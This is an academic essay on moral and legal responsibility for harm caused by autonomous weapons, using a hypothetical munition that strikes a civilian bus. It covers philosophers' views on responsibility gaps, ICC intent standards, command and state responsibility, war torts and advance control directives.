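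Himmelreich describes what the commander controls as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed". The problem is that this is true whatever happens once the weapon is in the air, so control over it is just control over the launch. A commander would have the same control with an excellent munition as with one that hits every bus it detects. The control that matters is over a risk of roughly known size, such as a one in a thousand chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Himmelreich expects armed forces to test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. A commander whose ministry hid the test report would not have that information.

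### Responsibility for acting together

Sparrow considers each candidate for blame separately and rules each one out. The philosopher Seumas Miller's work suggests that this may overlook people's responsibility for what they do together. Miller (2025) says, roughly, that people act jointly when each intentionally does their part to achieve an end that they all share, and that each has only because the others do. Suppose a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, a drone crew confirms this from video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part, and all of them are jointly responsible for the killing. On Miller's account, only individuals bear this responsibility, so explaining it does not require a group mind.

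The commander and the operator in the convoy case clearly act together. It is less clear that the developer acts with them, because a developer who finished the classifier two years earlier and never heard of this convoy shares at most the general aim that the munition should hit military trucks.

Miller includes designers and manufacturers for another reason, their knowledge, which would make them responsible even if they had not acted jointly. He holds that leaders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible if it does unjust harm, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. In one of his examples, which is almost the convoy case, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one when nobody can intervene. This argument is useful to Sparrow's critics because it makes the unpredictability that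 was supposed to excuse people a reason to hold them responsible.

Miller distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness. He thinks a somewhat unpredictable weapon may still be acceptable under strict conditions, for example if it has a small charge and a short range and civilians left the area long ago. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after launch, which rules out the munition if nobody can recall it. If an acceptable weapon kills a civilian anyway, the people who deployed it are responsible in his sense, but it is not clear that they deserve blame. His account therefore does more to close a gap in answerability than a gap in culpability.

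Miller is also slightly less confident in his October 2025 journal article than in a policy note from that April. In the note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) says that there is no gap in moral responsibility, even if there is a legal one. In the article, he says that there is "arguably" no moral gap, and adds that institutions can close gaps by redesigning people's roles. An army could make a named officer responsible for checking how every new classifier treats buses, a duty that perhaps nobody had before.

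### When everyone has been careful

Some cases are easy, as Oimann notes, because someone deliberately programs or uses a weapon to attack civilians. The hard cases are those where a weapon does harm although no one intended the harm or was careless. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) describes a case in which everybody does what they can to foresee how a weapon might fail, but the weapon still attacks indiscriminately.

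Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that this leaves no gap either. If everyone was careful, no one deserves blame, so none is missing. If someone was careless, designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. On this view, Matthias's two Mars accidents should be treated alike. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable.

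A defender of the gap could reply that a death no one is to blame for is different if a human who did the same thing would have been guilty. Himmelreich builds this comparison into his definition of a gap. The comparison supports the defender's reply in the case of Sparrow's aircraft, because a pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a criminal. The bus case is less clear, since a careful pilot might also mistake a bus for a truck in bad light and deserve no blame.

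In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Königs challenges people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. He is willing to suppose that they occur, but doubts that we should be concerned. A critic replies, in an abstract in Oxford University's research archive, that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This settles very little, because we can still ask, without using the word "gap", why it is bad if someone dies and nobody deserves blame. The families may go without compensation or an explanation, but a state can provide both without finding anyone guilty. The deterrent effect of blame is harder to replace, though there is not much to deter if everyone was already careful.

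Lukas Filler doubts that the technology causes gaps in responsibility. His 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, written for the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, attributes every such gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He fears that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash", so that killing feels like something a system approved rather than something they chose. He argues that as weapons become too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility moves "upstream" to the people who test them, write the rules and authorise their use. In his view, commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to let it kill.

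This diagnosis of the convoy case is plausible if the ministry hid the report or the commander never asked about buses, but it is less convincing for hard cases. Filler compares a commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The navy removes her anyway, because command and responsibility go together. But he also says leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that can act responsibly without them. If the captain had trained her crew well and chosen sensible officers, the navy might still have reason to replace her, but that would not show she deserved blame.

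Filler partly accepts this. He thinks that even a justified decision to use force leaves a moral burden, and that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it would have spared civilians. So a commander may have good reason to feel terrible about a strike even though nobody should punish them for it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard take the gap more seriously. They want responsibility for a weapon's actions to be justified, fair and accepted by the person held responsible as a judgement on their own character. Unpredictable weapons make this difficult, because the people who use them neither intend nor foresee everything the weapons do.

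Taddeo and Blanchard's solution is a "moral gambit". A person who decides to design, develop or use the weapon knows that it may do something nobody predicted, hopes that it will not, and accepts responsibility in advance in case it does. The person has to understand the risks and have a real choice, so an army cannot order anyone to take the gambit or make it an automatic part of a rank. The army also has to help by buying interpretable systems, assessing how predictable they are, keeping records and setting up a way to make amends.

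Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal autonomous weapons, because with lethal ones a person would be gambling with other people's lives. Armies must follow the rule of distinguishing civilians from combatants, and they argue that an army cannot do this with a weapon that selects human targets unpredictably. Enemy soldiers are a harder case, since many philosophers think that soldiers give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that even if this is true, soldiers expect the enemy to kill them deliberately and under certain norms, not because somebody lost a bet on how a machine would behave.

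The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less clear than this suggests, because Taddeo and Blanchard draw it by the purpose of using a weapon, not by its effects. A munition that an army sends against unoccupied radar stations counts as non-lethal, although it could kill a busload of people if it mistook their bus for a radar. They recognise this danger and require the army to reduce the risk of deaths as far as possible. But the person taking the gambit is still risking lives, even if the risk is lower. If a low enough risk can justify this for the radar weapon, we need a further reason why it never could for a weapon aimed at soldiers. The argument about deliberate killing may provide one for the soldiers' deaths, but it does not distinguish between two weapons that are equally likely to kill civilians by mistake.

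Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high standing accepts responsibility for a machine's actions in exchange for the prestige of an office. This agreement may be the only thing that connects the person to what the machine does. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this makes people responsible in name only and risks creating scapegoats.

Some responsibilities do work this way, but blame does not seem to. A general who promises to compensate victims owes them compensation, and one who promises to explain every strike owes them explanations. But suppose two operators know the same things about the munition and launch it in the same circumstances. One has signed a statement accepting responsibility for whatever happens, and the other has refused. If both munitions hit buses, it would be odd to think only the operator who signed could be culpable.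 It would be just as odd to blame a general who had signed for every munition in the army but was in a coma when the ministry approved this one.

In the moral gambit, the conditions for accepting responsibility probably matter more than the acceptance itself. Someone who understands the risk, is free to refuse and goes ahead is responsible for taking that risk even without formally accepting responsibility. Requiring a signature may still be useful, because it gives the officer a strong motive to ask about buses before the launch.

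### Whom people blame

Sparrow expected most people to "baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible. Kneer and Christen tested this with a survey based on his example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, then excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, which left 307. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was an AI system called EMEX2. They rated each party's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

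Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human.

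The table gives both differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated above AI pilot | General rated higher with AI pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

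The average for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the versions. It looks as if participants wanted to assign a certain amount of responsibility for the crime, and gave the general more of it when the pilot was a machine.

Kneer and Christen's results for the general contradict their statement that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain who work with an autonomous system. Participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot, though still less responsible than they held the human pilot. If an army replaced its pilots with machines, the public might therefore blame its generals more but its people less overall, because some of the blame would go to the machines.

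The survey, like Sparrow's example, involves a deliberate war crime, so we cannot infer from it how people would react to a mistake like the one with the bus. Participants were also responding to a short story and could not punish anyone.

The findings matter because of what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. People may then punish the wrong person or lose trust in the law. The survey supports the claim that people want someone to punish, since participants did look for someone to hold responsible. Manufacturers and armies could also exploit people's willingness to blame machines.

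However, Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that these retributive intuitions cannot justify punishment when a robot does harm and no one is clearly to blame. The survey results are another reason for caution, since many of the same people held the machine responsible, even though on Sparrow's view a machine cannot be punished.

Intuitions would matter more on some definitions of the problem. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. On this definition, a survey could help show that a gap exists, but not whether to correct the theories or the intuitions. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to an older dispute about how much weight theories of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment.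 Even philosophers who give such attitudes great weight usually ask whether resentment is appropriate, and a survey of how many people feel resentment does not answer that question.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about whether control over a type of outcome is enough for responsibility. In a footnote, Matthias considers the possibility that we know statistically how learning machines behave, for example that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this knowledge doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help answer who is responsible. Himmelreich has to disagree, because the commander he describes controls only a risk.

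Himmelreich is more convincing here. Someone who fires into a crowd knows only the odds of hitting anyone, and so does a doctor who prescribes a drug with a rare but fatal side effect. Because they know the odds, both are responsible for the decision and must be able to defend it, even though they couldn't have known who would die. This doesn't make them guilty, as the doctor may well have been right to prescribe the drug.

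Matthias's doubt is more reasonable if the statistics don't cover the situations the weapon will face. A commander who has only an average error rate for all vehicles knows little about the error rate for buses in low sun. If nobody can estimate the risk where the weapon will fly, the commander controls only whether to launch it.

The other disagreement is about whether knowingly accepting uncertainty is culpable. It cannot always be, because every driver and surgeon does it. It depends on how large the risk is, what the attack is meant to achieve, and how easily someone could have learned more. A commander may do nothing wrong by accepting a risk that thorough testing has shown to be small in order to stop ammunition from reaching a besieged town, but it is reckless to launch an untested munition over a bus route to save half a day's work.

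If a weapon is so unpredictable that nobody can put a limit on the harm it might do, launching it near civilians is reckless, and whoever knowingly does so is to blame. If people have good evidence that the risk is small and worth taking, a death may be a blameless accident, like many deaths from artillery. For the gap argument to identify more than such accidents, a weapon would have to be too unpredictable for anyone to be responsible for what it does, yet predictable enough for using it to be reasonable, and it is hard to describe such a weapon.

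The hardest case is one in which people reasonably but wrongly believe that a weapon is predictable. Suppose the developer tested the classifier on thousands of buses, the ministry published the results, and the commander read them, but a new reflective paint on the bus made the classifier misidentify it in a way no expert had thought of. Perhaps nobody is to blame for that strike. But once an inquiry has found the cause, the next commander who sends the same munition over a road used by buses with that paint cannot use the same excuse.

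## War crimes law, commanders and states

A commander can be reckless and deserve blame without being a war criminal. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute, and its prosecutors must prove every element of a defined crime. The most obvious charge in the convoy case comes from Article 8 of the treaty, which makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities.

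In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) separates the act of directing an attack from the circumstances that make it criminal. Those circumstances are that the people under attack are civilians and that the attack has a connection, or nexus, with an armed conflict. Prosecutors need not show that anyone died, so they could bring the charge even if a munition dived at a bus carrying civilians and missed.

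Gaeta holds that the person who uses the weapon performs the act, even when software picks the target, just as a gunner does when a faulty shell lands on a school. If the munition hits a bus, the operator therefore cannot argue that the munition, and not the operator, attacked it. The operator's best chance of acquittal is to contest what they knew and wanted.

Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule applies. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and the operator certainly meant to launch. Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. According to Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the ICC's appeals judges have required virtual certainty about future events. Gaeta adds that the court's Elements of Crimes, which spells out each offence, applies Article 30 to the circumstances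 as well as the act. It is therefore not enough that the operator meant to attack a target that turned out to be civilian.

### Intent at 06:00

Criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to coincide with the act. A driver who accidentally kills a pedestrian and is then glad to learn the victim was an old enemy has not committed murder. If the criminal act in the convoy case is the launch, the court has to consider the operator's state of mind at 06:00.

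An operator's purpose can easily include an attack that happens hours after launch. An operator who launches a munition at 06:00 at a road where buses run, wanting to kill passengers, already intends to attack civilians, even though the munition won't select a bus until 11:40. Knowledge is harder to establish. The munition had no target at 06:00, so the operator could not have known who the target was. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the operator was virtually certain the munition would later hit civilians.

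In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), a professor of international law, describes a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are there. Dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. The soldier is not guilty of a war crime.

If a scout reports at 09:00 that buses are using the road and nobody can recall the munition, the report comes too late to make the launch a crime. If the operator can recall it and does nothing, prosecutors could argue that the attack was still going on. English judges reasoned this way in 1968 about a driver named Fagan, who accidentally stopped his car on a policeman's foot and then refused to move it. They treated the episode as one continuing act, so he could be convicted of assault even though he formed the intent only after stopping.

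International judges need not follow an English case, but the wording of the Rome Statute gives the argument some support. Gaeta observes that "directing" an attack seems to include every step in deciding on it, whereas "launching" one seems limited to the use of force. On that reading, "directing" would cover the commander's approval the evening before.

The ability to recall a munition protects civilians, but it also exposes the operator to prosecution for failing to recall it. An army that cared mainly about keeping its operators out of court would therefore have a reason to buy munitions that nobody can recall.

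### Knowing the risk

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Courts differ on whether it is enough for a conviction. According to Gaeta, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required intent only for the attack itself and accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal found it sufficient that an attacker "should have been aware" of a victim's civilian status. That wording sounds closer to negligence, since it could cover an attacker who failed to notice that the victim was a civilian. A Bosnian court took a similar approach in 2009.

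The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers attacks on civilians that are committed "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. Spadaro notes that, according to the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness.

Convictions are harder to obtain at the ICC. Gaeta concludes that the court apparently cannot prosecute attacks that are merely indiscriminate, except those whose expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Even that exception applies only in wars between states. A commander who fires into a town without caring what the shells hit might therefore escape conviction there, unless judges read "intentionally" broadly enough to include serious risk-taking.

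### The developer

The easiest developer to convict would be a saboteur who secretly trained the classifier to label buses as trucks. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be convicted of committing a crime through someone who is innocent, and here the commander and operator would be unknowingly carrying out the saboteur's crime.

The case is harder when a developer merely knew about the fault and delivered the software anyway. Heller imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it cannot distinguish their uniforms from military ones. The officer who activated it did not know this, but the programmer did. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there is no accountability gap.

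The example shows that the programmer is culpable, but it is doubtful that the ICC could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting normally requires a crime to assist, and the officer in the example did not commit one. The Rome Statute also requires someone who aids and abets to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas the programmer presumably wanted to finish a contract.

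A developer's strongest defence is that the work was done before the conflict. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime on weapons that are not meant for a particular war. Gaeta concludes that in principle they cannot be responsible for war crimes that result from a system failure. Marta Bo, another specialist in international criminal law, disagrees. According to Gaeta, Bo argues that programmers keep a significant degree of control even while someone else uses the weapon, and could be responsible if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime.

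Bo's position seems more persuasive when applied to a saboteur, who should not escape liability just because the training finished before the war began. It is less persuasive for a developer who was only careless, since the ICC would not convict a careless soldier either. The timing defence also weakens if the developer trained the classifier after the war began or sent out a faulty update during it.

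Article 36 of the 1977 protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta also suggests that if this duty bound the individuals who develop and acquire weapons, a serious breach of it might be a crime. Gaeta presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet explored properly. In the convoy case, such a crime would fit the ministry officials who hid a test report better than the developer who wrote one.

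### The commander and the operator

The strongest charge against the commander is that they had read about the classifier's errors with buses, knew that a bus route crossed the area, and approved the strikes anyway. Even this might fail at the ICC if the court requires the commander to have been virtually certain that the munition would attack a bus. Suppose the classifier mislabels one bus in ten, and twenty buses will pass before any truck does. If the errors are independent, the chance that the munition will dive at a bus is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Approving the strikes at those odds would be extremely reckless, but it would not meet that standard.

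The table gives the likely results, assuming that prosecutors can prove the facts.

| The commander's state of mind | At the ICC | In a court that accepts recklessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted the munition to hit a bus | Conviction | Conviction |
| Was virtually certain that it would hit one | Probably conviction | Conviction |
| Knew of a serious risk and accepted it | Probably acquittal | Conviction |
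| Never asked about buses | Acquittal | Acquittal, unless "should have been aware" is enough |
| Asked, and received a false answer | Acquittal | Acquittal |

The answer in the second row is "probably" because the ICC may require more than certainty that deaths will result. Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites a 2008 decision of the court for the view that such crimes require direct intent. If judges take direct intent to mean purpose, a commander who regretted the passengers' deaths in advance would have a defence.

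Earlier accidents with the same weapon would help the prosecution. Gaeta thinks that someone who uses a weapon after it has hit unintended targets could have the necessary intent, and Heller says that an operator in that position could hardly plead ignorance. But one earlier accident proves only that the commander knew another could happen, which supports a charge of recklessness better than a charge that requires virtual certainty.

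The operator is in a similar position to the commander but usually knows less. The strongest charge would be against an operator who saw the bus on a video feed, could have aborted, and let the munition continue. An operator who could see nothing after the launch has a strong defence. Heller points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank is not guilty of a war crime if it turns out to be a Red Cross ambulance. The operator who could not see the bus did not make even that mistake, because he had no belief about the vehicle.

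### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to offer a way around these difficulties. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of what subordinates did. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three elements:

1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes.
2. The accused knew about the crimes or should have known.
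3. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

The second element makes the doctrine attractive to people who worry about autonomous weapons, because a military commander can be guilty under Article 28 for crimes they should have known about. That is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, and it seems to cover the commander who never asked about buses.

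Spadaro argues that command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons. The doctrine requires a superior to have "effective control" over subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent, punish or report their crimes. When ICC judges tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, they listed signs of such control, including the power to promote, remove and discipline members of the forces. None of this applies naturally to a munition. A commander can withdraw a munition or limit it to a certain area, but commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, and ordinary weapons such as rifles are not considered subordinates.

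The duty to punish is also hard to apply, because a commander cannot discipline a munition or hand it over to prosecutors. If a munition counted as a subordinate, even a conscientious commander would be unable to fulfil part of the duty.

The most serious obstacle is that a superior's guilt derives from someone else's crime, and the munition cannot have the intent that a war crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that the outward act should be enough. As Spadaro explains their argument, a superior can be responsible even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, so the machine's lack of a guilty mind should not matter either. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Stretching the doctrine this far would in effect make commanders guilty of negligence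 with a weapon, and lawmakers could instead make that a crime openly.

Treating the operator as the subordinate does not help either. The operator is under the commander's control, but an operator who lacked intent and knowledge committed no crime, so neither the commander nor anyone higher is liable under Article 28.

The doctrine works when a human subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator deliberately let the munition hit the bus, a commander who knew and did nothing could be responsible. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine helps define a superior's duties. Commanders should make sure that operators know how a weapon fails and how to deactivate it, limit where and for how long it flies, and obtain reports on what it hits. Nobody may have committed a crime in the first unlawful strike, but it puts the superior and the operator on notice. To avoid responsibility after that, the commander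 may have to stop using the system until someone has corrected it.

### Is the gap special to machines?

Heller accepts that some strikes by autonomous weapons will be so unexpected that no human is criminally responsible, but he objects that this is already true of some strikes by human soldiers. A bombardier is innocent if an unexpected wind carries bombs into a civilian area, and so is a drone operator who attacks mourners at a funeral because he genuinely believes they are Taliban fighters. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He concludes that accountability is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if they widen the existing gap.

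The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Heller's article, then two replies and a rejoinder. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but argues that no one should accept it as inevitable. Targeting involves many people, and each can believe that the fault lay elsewhere. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how a planner can blame pressure from the commander while the commander blames poor intelligence. On this view, calling a death a "mistake" may hide a failure of the whole system.

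Bo also thinks that Heller's comparison separates humans and machines, although armies use them together. Software suggests targets, people approve them, and each affects the other's errors. One Israeli source told the magazine +972 that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. It would make little sense to ask whether a resulting error was the human's or the machine's.

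Bo expects criminal law to shift towards people who fail to supervise a system or who knowingly take risks with one. The case in the third row of the table would then end in a conviction. Bo is less convincing on whether a strike caused by a system failure is the user's act. Bo cites Gaeta for the point that this is unclear, but Gaeta raises the question and firmly concludes that the strike is the user's act.

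Heller compared autonomous weapons to older practices in which soldiers do not know exactly whom they will hit, such as firing into an area to find out whether the enemy is there. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill someone. They doubt that programming a system in advance, without knowing exactly what it will do, involves as much human judgement as deciding to kill in the moment. This moral objection would not by itself help a prosecutor, because a court can convict someone who set a deadly trap weeks before anyone walked into it.

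Heller defends comparing humans with machines in his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He argues, on grounds he calls consequentialist, that armies should use an autonomous weapon only where it can follow the law of war at least as well as human soldiers, and that whether it can is a matter of evidence. He does not return to accountability, so he does not answer Bo's point that the existence of a gap is a poor reason to tolerate it.

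Heller is right about single strikes. If a careful pilot and a well-tested munition both mistake a bus for a truck, a court could convict no one in either case. The two differ over many strikes, because one pilot's mistake reveals little about the next pilot, while every munition with the same classifier has the same fault. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a fleet of autonomous weapons could fail in the same way at the same time. A hundred munitions launched on one morning could therefore hit many buses before anyone was on notice. After that morning, a commander who kept using the munition would be easier to convict than one who kept sending fallible pilots.

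### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under rules the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even if they exceed their orders.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that attribution to a state depends on a legal rule, not on proof that a particular person intended or caused the harm. Distance therefore matters much less. A soldier's decision to use the weapon would be enough to connect the strike with the state, so a lawyer for the bus passengers' families would not have to trace the classifier's label back through the operator to someone's state of mind.

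Bérénice Boutin argues that if nobody can intervene after an autonomous weapon is launched, its link to human conduct is too weak for ordinary attribution. Boutin suggests treating such weapons as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that attribution has never depended on causal links. Gaeta also points out that Boutin accepts the decision to use a system as a sufficient link when an operator could override it but would struggle to in practice. It is hard to see why the same decision should count for less when there is no override.

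The harder question is whether the state has breached an obligation. Pacholska imagines a base with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, human sentries also judge them hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires by itself.

Pacholska thinks the first version might not breach the rule against attacking civilians. Some states and tribunals read that rule as requiring intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake would not violate it. In 2005, for example, a commission that heard claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but did not find the shelling unlawful without evidence of intent or other unlawful conduct. Gaeta disagrees, holding that even a reasonable mistake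 breaches the rule.

According to Pacholska, the second version is a breach because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The wrongful conduct was the commander's decision to use such a system, and that decision is attributable to the state.

The strike on the bus is closer to the second version, since nobody checked the target. The state might answer that checking was impossible after 06:00, but its own choice of weapon made it so. Pacholska quotes the view that people who cannot foresee that a weapon will attack only lawful targets cannot meet their obligations. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every weapon, because all weapons sometimes miss. A more reasonable test would be whether the state had good evidence that the munition could distinguish buses from trucks on roads like this one. If its ministry hid a report that the munition could not, the commander's honest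 mistake is a poor defence for the state, even if it is a good one for the commander.

Pacholska worries that commanders could be treated unfairly if armies ever use weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation. A state's responsibility would then depend on finding that the commander had acted wrongfully, even if the weapon had passed every test. Pacholska proposes treating such weapons as "agents" of the state, solely for the purpose of attribution. Nobody has tried this, and it would not make the machine responsible.

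A chapter called *Accountability*, in a Cambridge University Press book, concludes that autonomy in weapons hardly affects how the law of state responsibility operates, but that this law is unlikely to be enough to restrain violations. The 1977 protocol obliges a state that breaks its rules to pay compensation "if the case demands", but victims generally have no international court where they can claim it. States often make voluntary payments instead, without admitting that they acted unlawfully.

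### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to compensate the victim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed an equivalent for armed conflict in *War Torts* (2016). She argues that nobody is directly liable under criminal law if nobody intended a violation or acted recklessly, and that states should therefore pay for the serious harm their autonomous weapons cause. This would be a form of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

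The 2016 proposal covered serious violations of the law of war. If Pacholska is right that an honest mistake may not be a violation, families like those of the bus passengers could still receive nothing. In a 2022 article also called *War Torts*, Crootof proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war, whatever weapon they used.

The wider version also avoids a bad incentive. If states had to pay for accidents with autonomous weapons but not for accidents with artillery, an army might choose artillery even where it would kill more civilians. But the wider version would be far more expensive, and the states that fight most have the least reason to agree to it. No-fault liability between states does have a precedent, since a country that launches a space object has to pay for damage the object does on the ground.

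Critics could also object that payment turns civilian deaths into an affordable cost. A rich state might prefer compensating families for a few bus strikes a year to fixing its classifier. This is a good reason not to let payment replace prosecution, but a weak argument against having both, because at present such a state may pay nothing. Families would not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they would still have to prove whose munition hit the bus, which would be hard because armies keep most of the relevant records secret.

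Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. No court seems to have ruled on harm by an autonomous weapon in a civil case either. The closest criminal cases concern cars. Gaeta mentions the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car, while on Autopilot, ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. Bo fears that judges in war crimes cases will likewise focus on the last human user, who in the convoy case is the operator.

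## Instructions and limits fixed before the system acts

A court is less likely to hold only the operator responsible if the people who made earlier decisions recorded what they decided and why. Some writers therefore want commanders and other users to write down their instructions and reasons before a system starts. Treaty negotiators have mostly tried the simpler approach of limiting how long, where and against what a weapon may act after the last human decision.

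### A directive signed before launch

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for commanders, to cover periods when nobody can intervene in what an autonomous system does. It resembles an advance care directive, in which people record which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt's proposal is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defences, and for systems that do so little for so long that people stop paying attention, such as a vessel crossing the deep ocean at a few knots. The munition in the convoy case partly fits both descriptions, since it circles for hours and then picks a target in moments.

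Before signing, the commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow fast systems down and speed slow ones up until a person can follow and judge each decision. Devitt suggests that the directive should then cover nine things:

1. What the system can do, including its range, sensors and weaknesses
2. The conditions it will work in, such as terrain and weather
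3. The missions it may carry out, and their limits
4. The laws and policies that apply
5. The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. Which functions the manufacturer is responsible for, and which the commander is
7. Safety procedures
8. What to do with a damaged system
9. What the system must record for later review

The sixth item is especially useful because it would make people discuss before the launch what the Florida jury had to decide after a death. Such an agreement would not bind a court or change what anyone deserves, but it would make it harder for the developer and the commander each to say that testing on buses was the other's job.

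The commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the system intimately. Devitt thinks higher commanders should generally understand a summary of it and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Devitt considers letting the whole team share responsibility, since many people contribute and nobody is in a hurry, but insists on tying acts of war to specific people so that other countries can judge whether those acts were legitimate.

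The medical comparison works well for consent. A patient's directive may be invalid if doctors misled the patient or left out important facts. Devitt similarly holds that a commander who was given only partial information to suit someone else's agenda did not act freely enough to be morally responsible. If the ministry hid the test report, the commander's signature would therefore do little to establish the commander's responsibility.

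Such documents have a less encouraging record in medicine, where patients began using them in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations rarely cover what later happens. Devitt hopes for better results with machines, because people can restrict a machine to a few functions and it will not change its mind. But patients changing their minds is only part of the problem, because the situation also changes, and road conditions can change over six hours just as a patient's condition can.

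The two cases also differ morally, because a patient makes decisions about their own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Devitt replies that commanders also risk legal responsibility and moral injury (the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong). Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the bus passengers still haven't agreed to anything. A directive can show what the commander knew and chose, but it cannot make the risk acceptable the way a patient's consent can.

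Devitt argues that any use of autonomous weapons that armies consider justified should have a directive, but does not argue that armies should use these weapons. The directive would need to be detailed. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor might report an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the object is a cardboard decoy, or when fog makes it label every vehicle a truck. An instruction to strike at 95% confidence is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the conditions in which someone has checked that figure.

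### An agent that neglects students

Baum and colleagues develop a similar idea for AI agents in civilian life. Their example is again the head of a research group, whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. If she approved every action, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she would miss things she cares about.

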